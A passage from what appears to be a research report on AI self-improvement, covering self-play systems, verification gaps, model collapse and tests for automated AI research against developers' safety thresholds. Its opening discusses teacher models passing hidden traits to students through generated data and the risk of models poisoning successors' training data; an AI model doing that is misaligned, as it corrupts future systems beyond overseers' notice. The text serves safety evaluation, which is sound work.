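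Anthropic already treats the two dangers separately. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it assesses "Poisoning the training data of future models" as a distinct way for a model to cause harm, and it has a threshold for misaligned systems that could influence their successors. That threshold is closer to the problem but doesn't quite fit, because it applies to systems capable of sabotage, whereas the teachers in these experiments passed on their traits without planning to and had access only to a list of numbers. Anthropic's planned search for training data that conflicts with its principles would probably miss these traits too, since nothing in a list of numbers conflicts with those principles.

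A better fit would be a rule that requires developers to record which model wrote each set of training data and whether the student and that model started from the same weights. The developer would test the student for the teacher's known faults and, if it later found another fault in the teacher, would know which other models to retest. Developers who fill in the EU template already name the models that generated their synthetic data, but they don't have to link each data set to the model that wrote it.

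## Self-play and problems the model sets itself

In self-play, the model sets its own challenges, which was one of the jobs people did in the run from A to B. The clearest example is still AlphaZero, which improved greatly by training on data it generated but came no closer to being able to do AI research.

### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights, but no human games. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every possible move and an estimate v of how the game will end. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore promising continuations and returns a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game is over. The rules then give the result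 z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training lowers

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict results. The second, a sum over the moves a, trains it to imitate the search. This is self-distillation, because the teacher is the same network with more computation. The third term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. Improving the network also improves the next search.

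AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to play games and 64 to train the network. After 700,000 training steps, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. It also played 100 games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, winning 90 and losing eight.

The rules gave every finished game an undisputed result, so AlphaZero could not win by fooling a judge. They also let AlphaZero play against itself, and an opponent of exactly its own strength kept the games difficult as it improved.

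However, the rules of chess provide a training signal only for chess. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and none of the three could write code. AlphaZero would therefore not qualify under either OpenAI's research-agent test or Anthropic's substitution route.

### Paying a model to write useful problems

Most language model tasks have no fixed rules and no opponent. In proposer-solver training, one copy of the model writes problems and another tries to solve them. The solver earns a point for each right answer. The proposer's reward needs more care, because the proposer would learn to write impossible problems if it earned points whenever the solver failed, and trivial ones if it earned points whenever the solver succeeded.

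Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the solver attempt each problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different formula:

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to problems that the solver can only just manage. A problem solved in one of ten attempts gets a reward of 0.9, and one solved in five of ten gets 0.5. R-Zero gives its highest reward, 1, when half the solver's answers match its most common answer, and only 0.2 when one in ten do. Huang, Yu and colleagues justify this with a theoretical result that the KL divergence between the solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the share of answers that match the most common one and β is a setting of the training method. This lower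 bound is largest when p is one half, which makes their choice reasonable but doesn't show that it is the best one, because the divergence itself may be largest at another value of p.

The two systems differ more in how they decide which answers are right. In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer, so the proposer doesn't need to supply it. R-Zero sets mathematics questions in ordinary language and has no equivalent way to check the answers, so it relies on a majority vote among the solver's own answers.

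### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of one pretrained model, called the Challenger and the Solver, and trains them in turn.

1. The Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. Suppose it writes a question and six of the Solver's ten answers are 42. Then p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. If the question belongs to a group of 16 similar ones in a batch of 128, the Challenger loses 16/128, or 0.125, for repetition and keeps 0.675.
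2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
3. The program keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The example passes, and 42 becomes its official answer.
4. The Solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps of GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the official one and 0 for any other.

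The next round begins with the improved Solver. If the right answer to the example was 40, step 4 rewarded a mistake. This happens often. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the official answers against GPT-4o's and found that 79 percent were right in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The questions were getting harder, as intended, and the majority was wrong more often.

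*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures what a model loses by judging its own answers, using a fixed set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved 31.0 percent of the puzzles before training, at best 44.8 percent after training on its own judgments, and 53.3 percent after training with the true solutions. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 53.6 percent with the true solutions and nearly matched that with its own judgments, at 52.8 percent, though it needed several rounds of criticism and revision to do so. A stronger model may therefore depend less on an outside checker, at least on puzzles like these.

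### Problems that a proof checker can settle

Proofs in formal mathematics can be checked almost as reliably as moves in chess. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained with Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof learned to find proofs for 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody has to know in advance how to prove a statement. Even a badly translated statement can be useful practice, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as translated.

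AlphaProof can also train on extra problems while working on a hard one. A language model writes problems related to the hard one, AlphaProof tries to prove them, and Lean checks the attempts. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaProof's problem-writer was a fixed version of Gemini, Google's general language model. Because only the prover improved, this was self-play just in a loose sense. When Bailey and colleagues tried a fixed problem-writer in their own system, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the problem-writer could produce and had less and less left to learn.

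Training the problem-writer is hard for a different reason, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded their problem-writer only for difficulty, it began to produce long, convoluted statements. More than 80 percent of them had conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with under 10 percent of the human-written theorems. The prover could solve many of these statements but learned little from them that helped with the real targets.

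Their solution, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the prover hasn't yet proved. The program multiplies this score by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as short and simple as human-written ones for roughly 200 rounds.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that a self-play theorem-proving system can increase the number of theorems it has proved exponentially if the theorems are sufficiently well connected to one another. The number of convoluted theorems could also grow exponentially, so Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer the problem-writer away from such theorems.

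### The gains, and how human-written problems compare

Software is another field where a program can check the work. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model damage real software projects and then repair them. In its first role, the model works out how to run a project's tests, removes or changes code so that some tests fail, and weakens the tests to hide the damage. In its second role, it sees which test requirements are missing and must fix the code so that the original tests pass. The comparison model trained on the same projects, but with bug descriptions, tests and commands that people had written or selected.

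The table compares this system and Self-Guided Self-Play with Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The R-Zero figure for human-written problems is an average of the scores that Huang, Yu and colleagues published for each test.

| System | Starting model | Measure | Result | With human-written problems | When progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Average of coding and mathematics scores | From 40.2% to 50.4% | 48.6% for the best rival | No stop reported at this size |
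| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of seven mathematics tests | From 42.6% to 49.9% | 50.6% | After three rounds |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | Up 10.4 points | Lower throughout training | No stop reported |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Share of 3,323 target theorems proved | Projected limit of 67.1% | Lower limit when training on the targets alone | Slowing but still rising after 200 rounds |

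Absolute Zero leads its rivals on a measure that averages coding and mathematics, which favours it because most of the rivals had specialised in one or the other. In mathematics alone, it scored 39.1 percent, while three models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8. Some of the tests are also very small. Its 20 percent on the 2024 AIME means six problems out of 30. Still, its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent even though it had practised only on programs it wrote itself, so some general skill must have carried over.

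Models trained with R-Zero came within a point of those trained on human-written problems. When Huang, Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero first and then trained on the human-labelled set, the model scored 2.35 points higher than with the human-labelled set alone. But the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.6 points in its fourth round of R-Zero, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model was already declining after its first. Wrong official answers explain only part of the decline, since the larger model kept improving with less accurate answers than the smaller one had when it began to decline.

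Self-Guided Self-Play ran for far longer. In its best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the target theorems after 6.3 million attempts than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The large model had four tries at each theorem, whereas the small one had trained on those same theorems for about 200 rounds, with eight tries at each per round. Every proof is valid, but the comparison doesn't show that the small model would do better on new theorems. The more telling result is that Self-Guided Self-Play proved nearly 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, which suggests that the self-set problems helped the model work up to theorems it couldn't otherwise prove. This comparison slightly favors Self-Guided Self-Play, because it leaves out any theorems that only ordinary reinforcement learning could prove.

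For a safety threshold, Self-play SWE-RL is the most important of the four because repairing software is part of an AI researcher's job. Its model also improved by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. In both tests, people had described the faults in ordinary language, and the model had seen no such descriptions during this training. A model that practises on software is improving at something that a threshold for automated research measures, whereas AlphaZero could have continued for years without approaching such a threshold. A developer who tests only for research ability would notice this improvement even without knowing that it came from self-play.

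### What people still provide

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both describe their training as using "zero data", meaning that people supplied no training problems or answers. The phrase fits AlphaZero better, because it began with random weights. The language models had already been trained on much of what people have written about mathematics and programming, and their gains depended heavily on the starting model. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter coding model gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2, while Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2.

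People supplied other things too:

| System | What decides whether an answer is right | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Three types of task, a list of forbidden software packages, one trivial starting program |
| R-Zero | The Solver's majority vote | Instructions on what subjects to cover and how hard the questions should be |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The project's tests | Real software projects, ready to run, and advice on how to create good bugs |
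| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | The target theorems and the Guide's scoring rules |

Some of these human contributions were ordinary research work that may look minor but had large effects. R-Zero's instructions specify competition problems that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve, so a person had already described the right kind of difficulty before the Challenger learned anything. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, but it did better after they told it to remove whole sections of code or undo past improvements. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws.

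People also decide when to stop training. Huang, Yu and colleagues reported their main results after the third round, which was the best point for the 4-billion-parameter model. The system couldn't have found that point from its own scores, because the Solver is rewarded for matching its earlier majority answer, whether or not that answer is right. The researchers needed outside tests with known answers to see that a fourth round made the model worse.

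Wei and colleagues also have a broader objection to the "zero" label. They argue that a person who could interact only with Python might learn everything about Python, but not the far larger body of knowledge in real software. By the same reasoning, a model that trains only on its own problems can't learn facts that are neither in its weights nor in the rules of its environment. Several newer systems therefore bring in outside material. The problem-writer in *INFUSER* (2026) works from documents, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine to train models that look things up. Dr. Zero matched or beat models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written questions, though people wrote most of the material a search engine finds.

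### How far "self-evolving" is accurate

Huang, Yu and colleagues call R-Zero "self-evolving", which is fair for the training problems, because the Challenger's questions change as the Solver improves and nobody selects them. The benefit of adapting the questions varies between experiments, though. With an untrained Challenger, R-Zero gained 2.4 points instead of 7.4, so teaching the Challenger to write better questions accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. In Absolute Zero's general 7-billion-parameter model, training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving the bug-writer feedback on how often the solver succeeded, but a model that only repaired bugs stored from earlier runs did worse than one that kept making new ones.

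In each system, the reward formula, the checker and the training method stay the same in every round, and the model cannot change them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, these systems are still closer to bounded self-refinement than to open-ended recursive self-improvement, although the model now chooses what to practise.

Choosing the practice material can still replace skilled work, which matters for Anthropic's attribution condition. Before a company can train a model to repair software, engineers normally have to find suitable faults, write or collect tests, and work out how to run them. In Self-play SWE-RL, the model did all of this for projects that people had already packaged, and training on its tasks gave better results than training on the human-made ones. If a developer's progress doubled mainly because its models were building training tasks on that scale, it would be hard to argue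 that no engineering had been automated. The argument would be much weaker for R-Zero, whose Challenger writes mathematics problems, roughly as a textbook author does.

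## Why the gains level off, and what would make them compound

Several of the systems described so far stopped improving after a few rounds. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model got worse in its fourth round, and a second round of ReST-EM lowered the test score in programming. If that pattern is general, a series of models trained on one another's outputs will soon stop improving and pose little of the danger that self-improvement thresholds are meant to address. But if each round can make the next one more productive, the series could improve faster than its developer can test it for safety.

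### The generation-verification gap

A model that learns from its own judgment can gain only about as much as that judgment improves its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a definition. Let J(f) be the average score of model f on some set of problems. A verifier g rates f's answers, and each answer then counts for more or less depending on its rating. In the simplest version, accepted answers count fully and rejected ones don't count at all. If J(f | g) is the average score after this reweighting, the generation-verification gap is

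gap(f, g) = J(f | g) − J(f)

For self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model gets each problem right 30 percent of the time, and accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 right ones and 28 wrong ones. About 46 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30 percent of all answers, so the gap is 16 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however few it accepted. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest possible gain. Here that is 16 out of 70, or 23 percent.

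If training reproduces the quality of the accepted answers with an error of at most ε, the new model's gain is within ε of the gap. Some models in *Mind the Gap* gained more than that, but only because they had learned to format their answers as the test required.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in 21 pretrained models by having each model generate 128 answers to each problem and then judge them. On grade-school mathematics, no model's gap exceeded 8 points, and some of the smallest models had no gap with most judging methods. The relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model gave its reasons and a score from 1 to 10.

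The gap also depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it was under 1 point even for a model that answered 41 percent correctly, presumably because checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it. Sudoku solutions are much easier to check than to find, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which solved 8.8 percent of a set of small puzzles, had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap, apparently because they couldn't check the solutions.

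When the researchers paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger solver narrowed it, because a better solver makes mistakes that are harder to spot. This may explain why the gains shrink over repeated rounds. Each round improves the solver, so verification helps less unless the verifier improves too. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

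### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that training a model on its own outputs can't create information the model lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that such training can still help, because a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract, and self-training makes it easier to extract. They call this process sharpening.

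A sharpened model answers each problem x with the answer y that the original model rates highest:

y*(x) = argmaxᵧ r(y | x)

The simplest rating r is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model can easily calculate this probability for any answer, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 percent. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90 percent, so that complete answer has a probability of 36 percent. A model that always picked the most likely next token would start with A and miss the most probable answer.

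Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by sampling 50 answers to each problem and choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely token at each step. Training on answers chosen this way then gave the model itself some of the benefit.

Sharpening has a natural end point. Once the model always gives its favourite answer, there is nothing left to sharpen, and some of those favourites will be wrong. The model must also come across its favourite answer in the first place, which Huang, Block and colleagues express as a coverage coefficient:

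C = E[1 / π(y*(x) | x)]

Here π is the original model's probability, and the average is over problems. C is 20 if the model writes the answer it scores highest one time in 20, and a million if it does so one time in a million. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples a sharpening method needs grows in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this dependence on C, but only under further assumptions about the model.

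### How the slowdown works

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. Let Uₛ be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer and Uᵥ its uncertainty about the answer it selects as the best of several. Lower is better for both, and G = Uₛ − Uᵥ is the gap between them. As training time t passes,

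dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α and β determine how fast solving and verifying improve, while k and b come from fitting the data. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

If α is larger than β, solving catches up with verifying and the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k. The total improvement in solving is then

α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Suppose the starting gap exceeds b/k by 1 unit. If verifying doesn't improve at all, solving improves by 1 unit in total. If verifying improves half as fast as solving, the total is 2 units, and if it improves 90 percent as fast, the total is 10.

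Sun and colleagues assume that solving improves faster than verifying (α > β), so the gains in their model were bound to level off. Under the same equations, if the two improved at the same rate, the gap between them would stay constant and progress would continue at a steady rate. For gains to compound, verifying would have to improve faster than solving, so that the gap widened and each round brought a bigger gain than the last. Neither case could continue forever, because uncertainty can't fall below zero.

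Sun and colleagues' data fit the levelling-off case well. They trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on its own selected answers for ten passes through the problems. Exponential curves explained over 90 percent of the variation in its uncertainty, and the gap narrowed. Its accuracy on the competition mathematics problems used in training rose from 30 to 45 percent. The main weakness is that the equations track confidence, not correctness, so a model that became more certain of its mistakes would seem to improve.

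### Whether judgment keeps up with problem-solving

Chen and colleagues trained models only to judge their own answers, and the models also became better at solving problems. These self-verification experiments are directly relevant to α and β. The table shows how accurately, in percent, their models judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
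|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model a better judge. That is true of the two smaller models, and it explains why a loop that trains only the solver would close the gap between solving and judging. The largest model is an exception, because training it to solve problems gave it most of the improvement in judging that training it to judge did. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if larger models improve at both together, their gains from self-training could last longer.

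A developer could also keep the gap open by training the judge directly, but in these experiments that training relied on reference answers from outside the model.

Qi and colleagues measured the gains from several rounds of training on a model's own judgments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles involving two or three people and tested it on puzzles involving up to eight. The model judged each of its solutions several times, and training favoured solutions it usually accepted over ones it usually rejected. Its accuracy rose from 31.0 percent before training to 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent after successive rounds, so the gains shrank from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. These results come from the best of several settings for how strict the judgment was. With the other settings, the third round lowered the score.

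When Qi and colleagues used the true solutions in the third round rather than the model's judgment, accuracy rose by 9.3 points instead of 0.8. The model could evidently still learn a great deal but lacked a reliable signal. Relying on the model's judgment also gained little on open-ended questions, where a flawed argument can look convincing. After training on a broad collection of them, the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose only from 75.8 to 77.4 percent.

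The gap between recognising a fact and producing it depends on how often the fact has appeared in the model's training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and taught them to eight models using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. The models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones much faster than the ability to recognise them.

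This result is compatible with the tiny gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, because the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked whether it was right. In self-training, the model has to write the right answer itself before it can accept it. Being able to recognise a fictional cure doesn't help if none of the model's attempts mention it, and a model that has never encountered a fact can neither recognise it nor produce it.

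Updated facts cause a different problem. After Davidson and colleagues taught the models a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If such a model filtered its own training data, it could fail to remove outdated answers.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

An outside checker removes the need for the model to be a good judge. Researchers disagree, however, about whether training with one teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

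pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem X 30 percent of the time and problem Y 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves X 90 percent of the time and never solves Y. Its average success rate on a single try has risen from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only X.

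In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the original models when given a few tries at each problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 tries. In another run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while success within 256 tries fell.

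With that many tries, a model might sometimes reach the right answer by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

Later experiments support them, though not strongly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But it already solved them 23.5 percent of the time on a single try, so they weren't far beyond it. The same study found that longer training did modestly improve reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on a single try by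 2.1 points but lowered its success within 64 tries from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute the leveling off to problems that a model fails on every try, because these give GRPO nothing to learn from. They used 256 tries per problem to find ones at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, success within 256 tries averaged 9.8 points higher than in the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So a little outside help raised the limit considerably, but the new solutions came from the teacher. They also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could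 solve.

Models that use tools may have more to discover for themselves. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Out of 100 of these questions, with 64 tries at each, the trained model solved five that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could. The gains and losses were the same on questions that needed two independent searches. If gains and losses were equally likely, a combined split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but needs a larger test. A copy trained to imitate expert searches did worse than the original on the chained questions.

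*KARL* (2026) reports a much larger effect, also with agents that look up information. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two tries beat the original model's best in 16. Sixteen tries are too few to show that the original could never do as well, but the trained model clearly needed far fewer tries.

On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the project about once in 38,000 tries. If training raises that to 99 percent, the model finishes more than one time in three. It hasn't learned any new steps, and a test that allows many tries at each step would show almost no change, but it can now complete a project that was practically impossible for it before. AI research consists largely of long projects, so a developer shouldn't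 dismiss better reliability as mere sharpening.

The dispute still matters for how long self-training can keep improving a model. If reinforcement learning only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, the trained model is limited to problems the original could already solve given many tries, at least when the problems are short. The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning usually stays near that limit in mathematics, and that hints, new problems or interaction with an environment can raise it.

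### Model collapse

Self-training can also cause model collapse, a decline that can occur when developers train each generation of models on the previous generation's outputs. Qi and colleagues list a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues among the studies that document this decline.

A simple statistical example shows how it can happen. Suppose a model represents people's heights by an average and a variance, a measure of spread. The model generates 100 heights, and the developer fits a new model to those 100 numbers alone. A sample tends to include too few extreme values, so the new model's variance is on average 1 percent lower than the previous model's. After 100 rounds of this, the expected variance is down to 37 percent of the original, and after 500 it is below 1 percent. By then the model almost never generates very tall or very short people, even though the expected loss in each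 round was small.

Keeping real data interrupts the process. If half of the heights in every generation are real measurements, unusual ones keep returning, and the expected variance stays within a few percent of the original. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that proposes accumulating real data alongside synthetic data as a remedy.

Filtering addresses a different part of the problem by stopping errors from passing to the next generation. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on answers it had judged itself, its chance of solving a problem at least once in many tries fell. It also fell when a much larger model did the judging, because the trained model settled on wrong answers that the judge accepted. It didn't fall when they filtered the answers by checking them against the true ones.

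Correct answers don't guarantee variety, though. Yue and colleagues also used reliable checkers, and their models still lost the ability to solve some of the harder problems. A filter that accepts every correct solution can't bring back a rare method once the model has stopped using it, so the safest approach is to filter the new data and keep some of the old. Frontier developers' training runs are much closer to this than to the example with heights, so collapse is a poor reason to assume that self-generated data can't keep improving a model.

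### Shrinking and growing gains

Suppose the first round of training adds a points to some measure of ability and every later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total approaches a/(1 − r) but stays below it. With a first gain of 10 points and r equal to one half, that limit is 20 points. If r is 1, every round adds 10 points. If r is above 1, the total has no limit. The table compares halving gains with gains that grow by 20 percent a round.

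| Rounds | Total when gains halve | Total when gains grow by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

The gains from the three self-judged rounds in Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment closely resembled the halving series but shrank faster, with r at about 0.3. At that rate, the model would have levelled off just below 45 percent. The two or three useful rounds in *Mind the Gap* and the exponential curves found by Sun and colleagues fit the same pattern. R-Zero did worse than any shrinking series because its fourth gain was negative.

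Self-Guided Self-Play, which used Lean to check its proofs, kept improving for far longer, but its gains were shrinking too. None of these language-model systems had gains that kept growing from round to round.

The equations of Sun and colleagues make clear why AlphaZero avoided an early plateau. Every improvement in the network also improved the search it learned from, so the search kept pace with the network. AlphaZero's gains still had a limit, because perfect chess play cannot be improved.

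An outside verifier mainly raises the limit on gains. In the puzzle experiment, the true solutions added 9.3 points when the model could gain almost nothing more from its own judgment, but one large gain doesn't make later ones larger. With a perfect verifier and a fixed set of problems, the model eventually solves every problem it can reach and gets no training signal from the rest. Progress is then limited by the supply of good problems instead of by good judgment. For r to stay above 1, the improved model would have to make the next round more productive, for instance by writing better problems, building checkers for new fields or finding better training methods. Finding better training methods is AI research in the ordinary sense, and building checkers is often engineering.

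Anthropic's threshold requires a trend that looks likely to bring even greater acceleration. If self-play doubled the pace of progress for a year but its gains were already shrinking, the developer would have a good argument that this condition wasn't met, even if self-play counted as automated research. The argument would fail if models were also taking over the work of writing problems and building checkers, because the gains might then stop shrinking.

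### A test for compounding

A developer could test for compounding by running at least four or five rounds, with the same computing power and human effort in each, and checking whether the gains grow. A percentage score can't pass 100, so it makes every successful series seem to level off. A measure with no fixed ceiling is better, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, or the amount of computing power the old methods would have needed to produce the same improvement.

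The developer should also check that later rounds benefit from better data and not just from more training. It could train one fresh copy of the original model on data from model A and another on an equal amount of data from a much later model in the series. If the two copies perform equally well, the later model isn't producing better training data, and the extra rounds only add more training. The ReST-EM experiment included a similar check in mathematics, where sampling from improved models added only 1.6 points over taking more samples from the original.

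The pace of improvement depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds. If every round adds 10 points but the rounds take eight weeks, then four, two and one, the pace doubles each time. Self-training can shorten rounds because a better model produces fewer answers that have to be discarded. That saving soon runs out, because the share of answers kept can't rise above 100%.

Finally, the developer should freeze the training code, the checkers and the instructions for writing problems during the test. Researchers normally improve these between rounds, and their work could make the gains grow even if the loop alone would produce smaller gains each round. If the gains stop growing once people stop changing the procedure, the researchers' work was causing the growth. If the growth continues until AI agents also stop changing the procedure, the developer has found automated research,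 regardless of how much the self-generated data contributed.

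## How AI's contribution to AI progress is measured

A developer who ran that test would know how much its self-generated data contributed. Actual threshold decisions are based on much less direct evidence, mainly AI agents' scores on research tasks, records of how staff use AI, and estimates of how fast a company's models are improving. Better self-training could affect several of these figures, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had.

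### Tests of agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do the developer's part of a run like the one from A to B. Each agent had ten hours on a single high-end chip, with internet access, to improve a small pretrained model's score on one test. It got no training data or starter code, so it had to find or write the data, choose a method and run the training. The benchmark combines four models of up to about 4 billion parameters with seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

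| What took the tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models, before any agent trained them | 7.5% |
| Models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Pretrained models, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The original developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

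The scores rose quickly, but some of the gain was fairly trivial. The pretrained models reached 18.1 percent with no training at all, just by seeing a few examples, so part of what the agents taught them was probably how to lay out an answer. On the science test, the models trained by Opus 4.6 scored 25.5 percent, up from 8.5, when random guessing would give 25. Rank and colleagues weight each test by

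w = 1/(official score − starting score)

which gives more weight to tests where even the original developers gained little. With those weights, the rise to roughly the level of guesswork on the science test accounts for almost 4 of the 15.7 points that Opus 4.6 gained.

The agents did better on narrow targets. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But Google had trained its version for many purposes, while the agent optimized for only this test.

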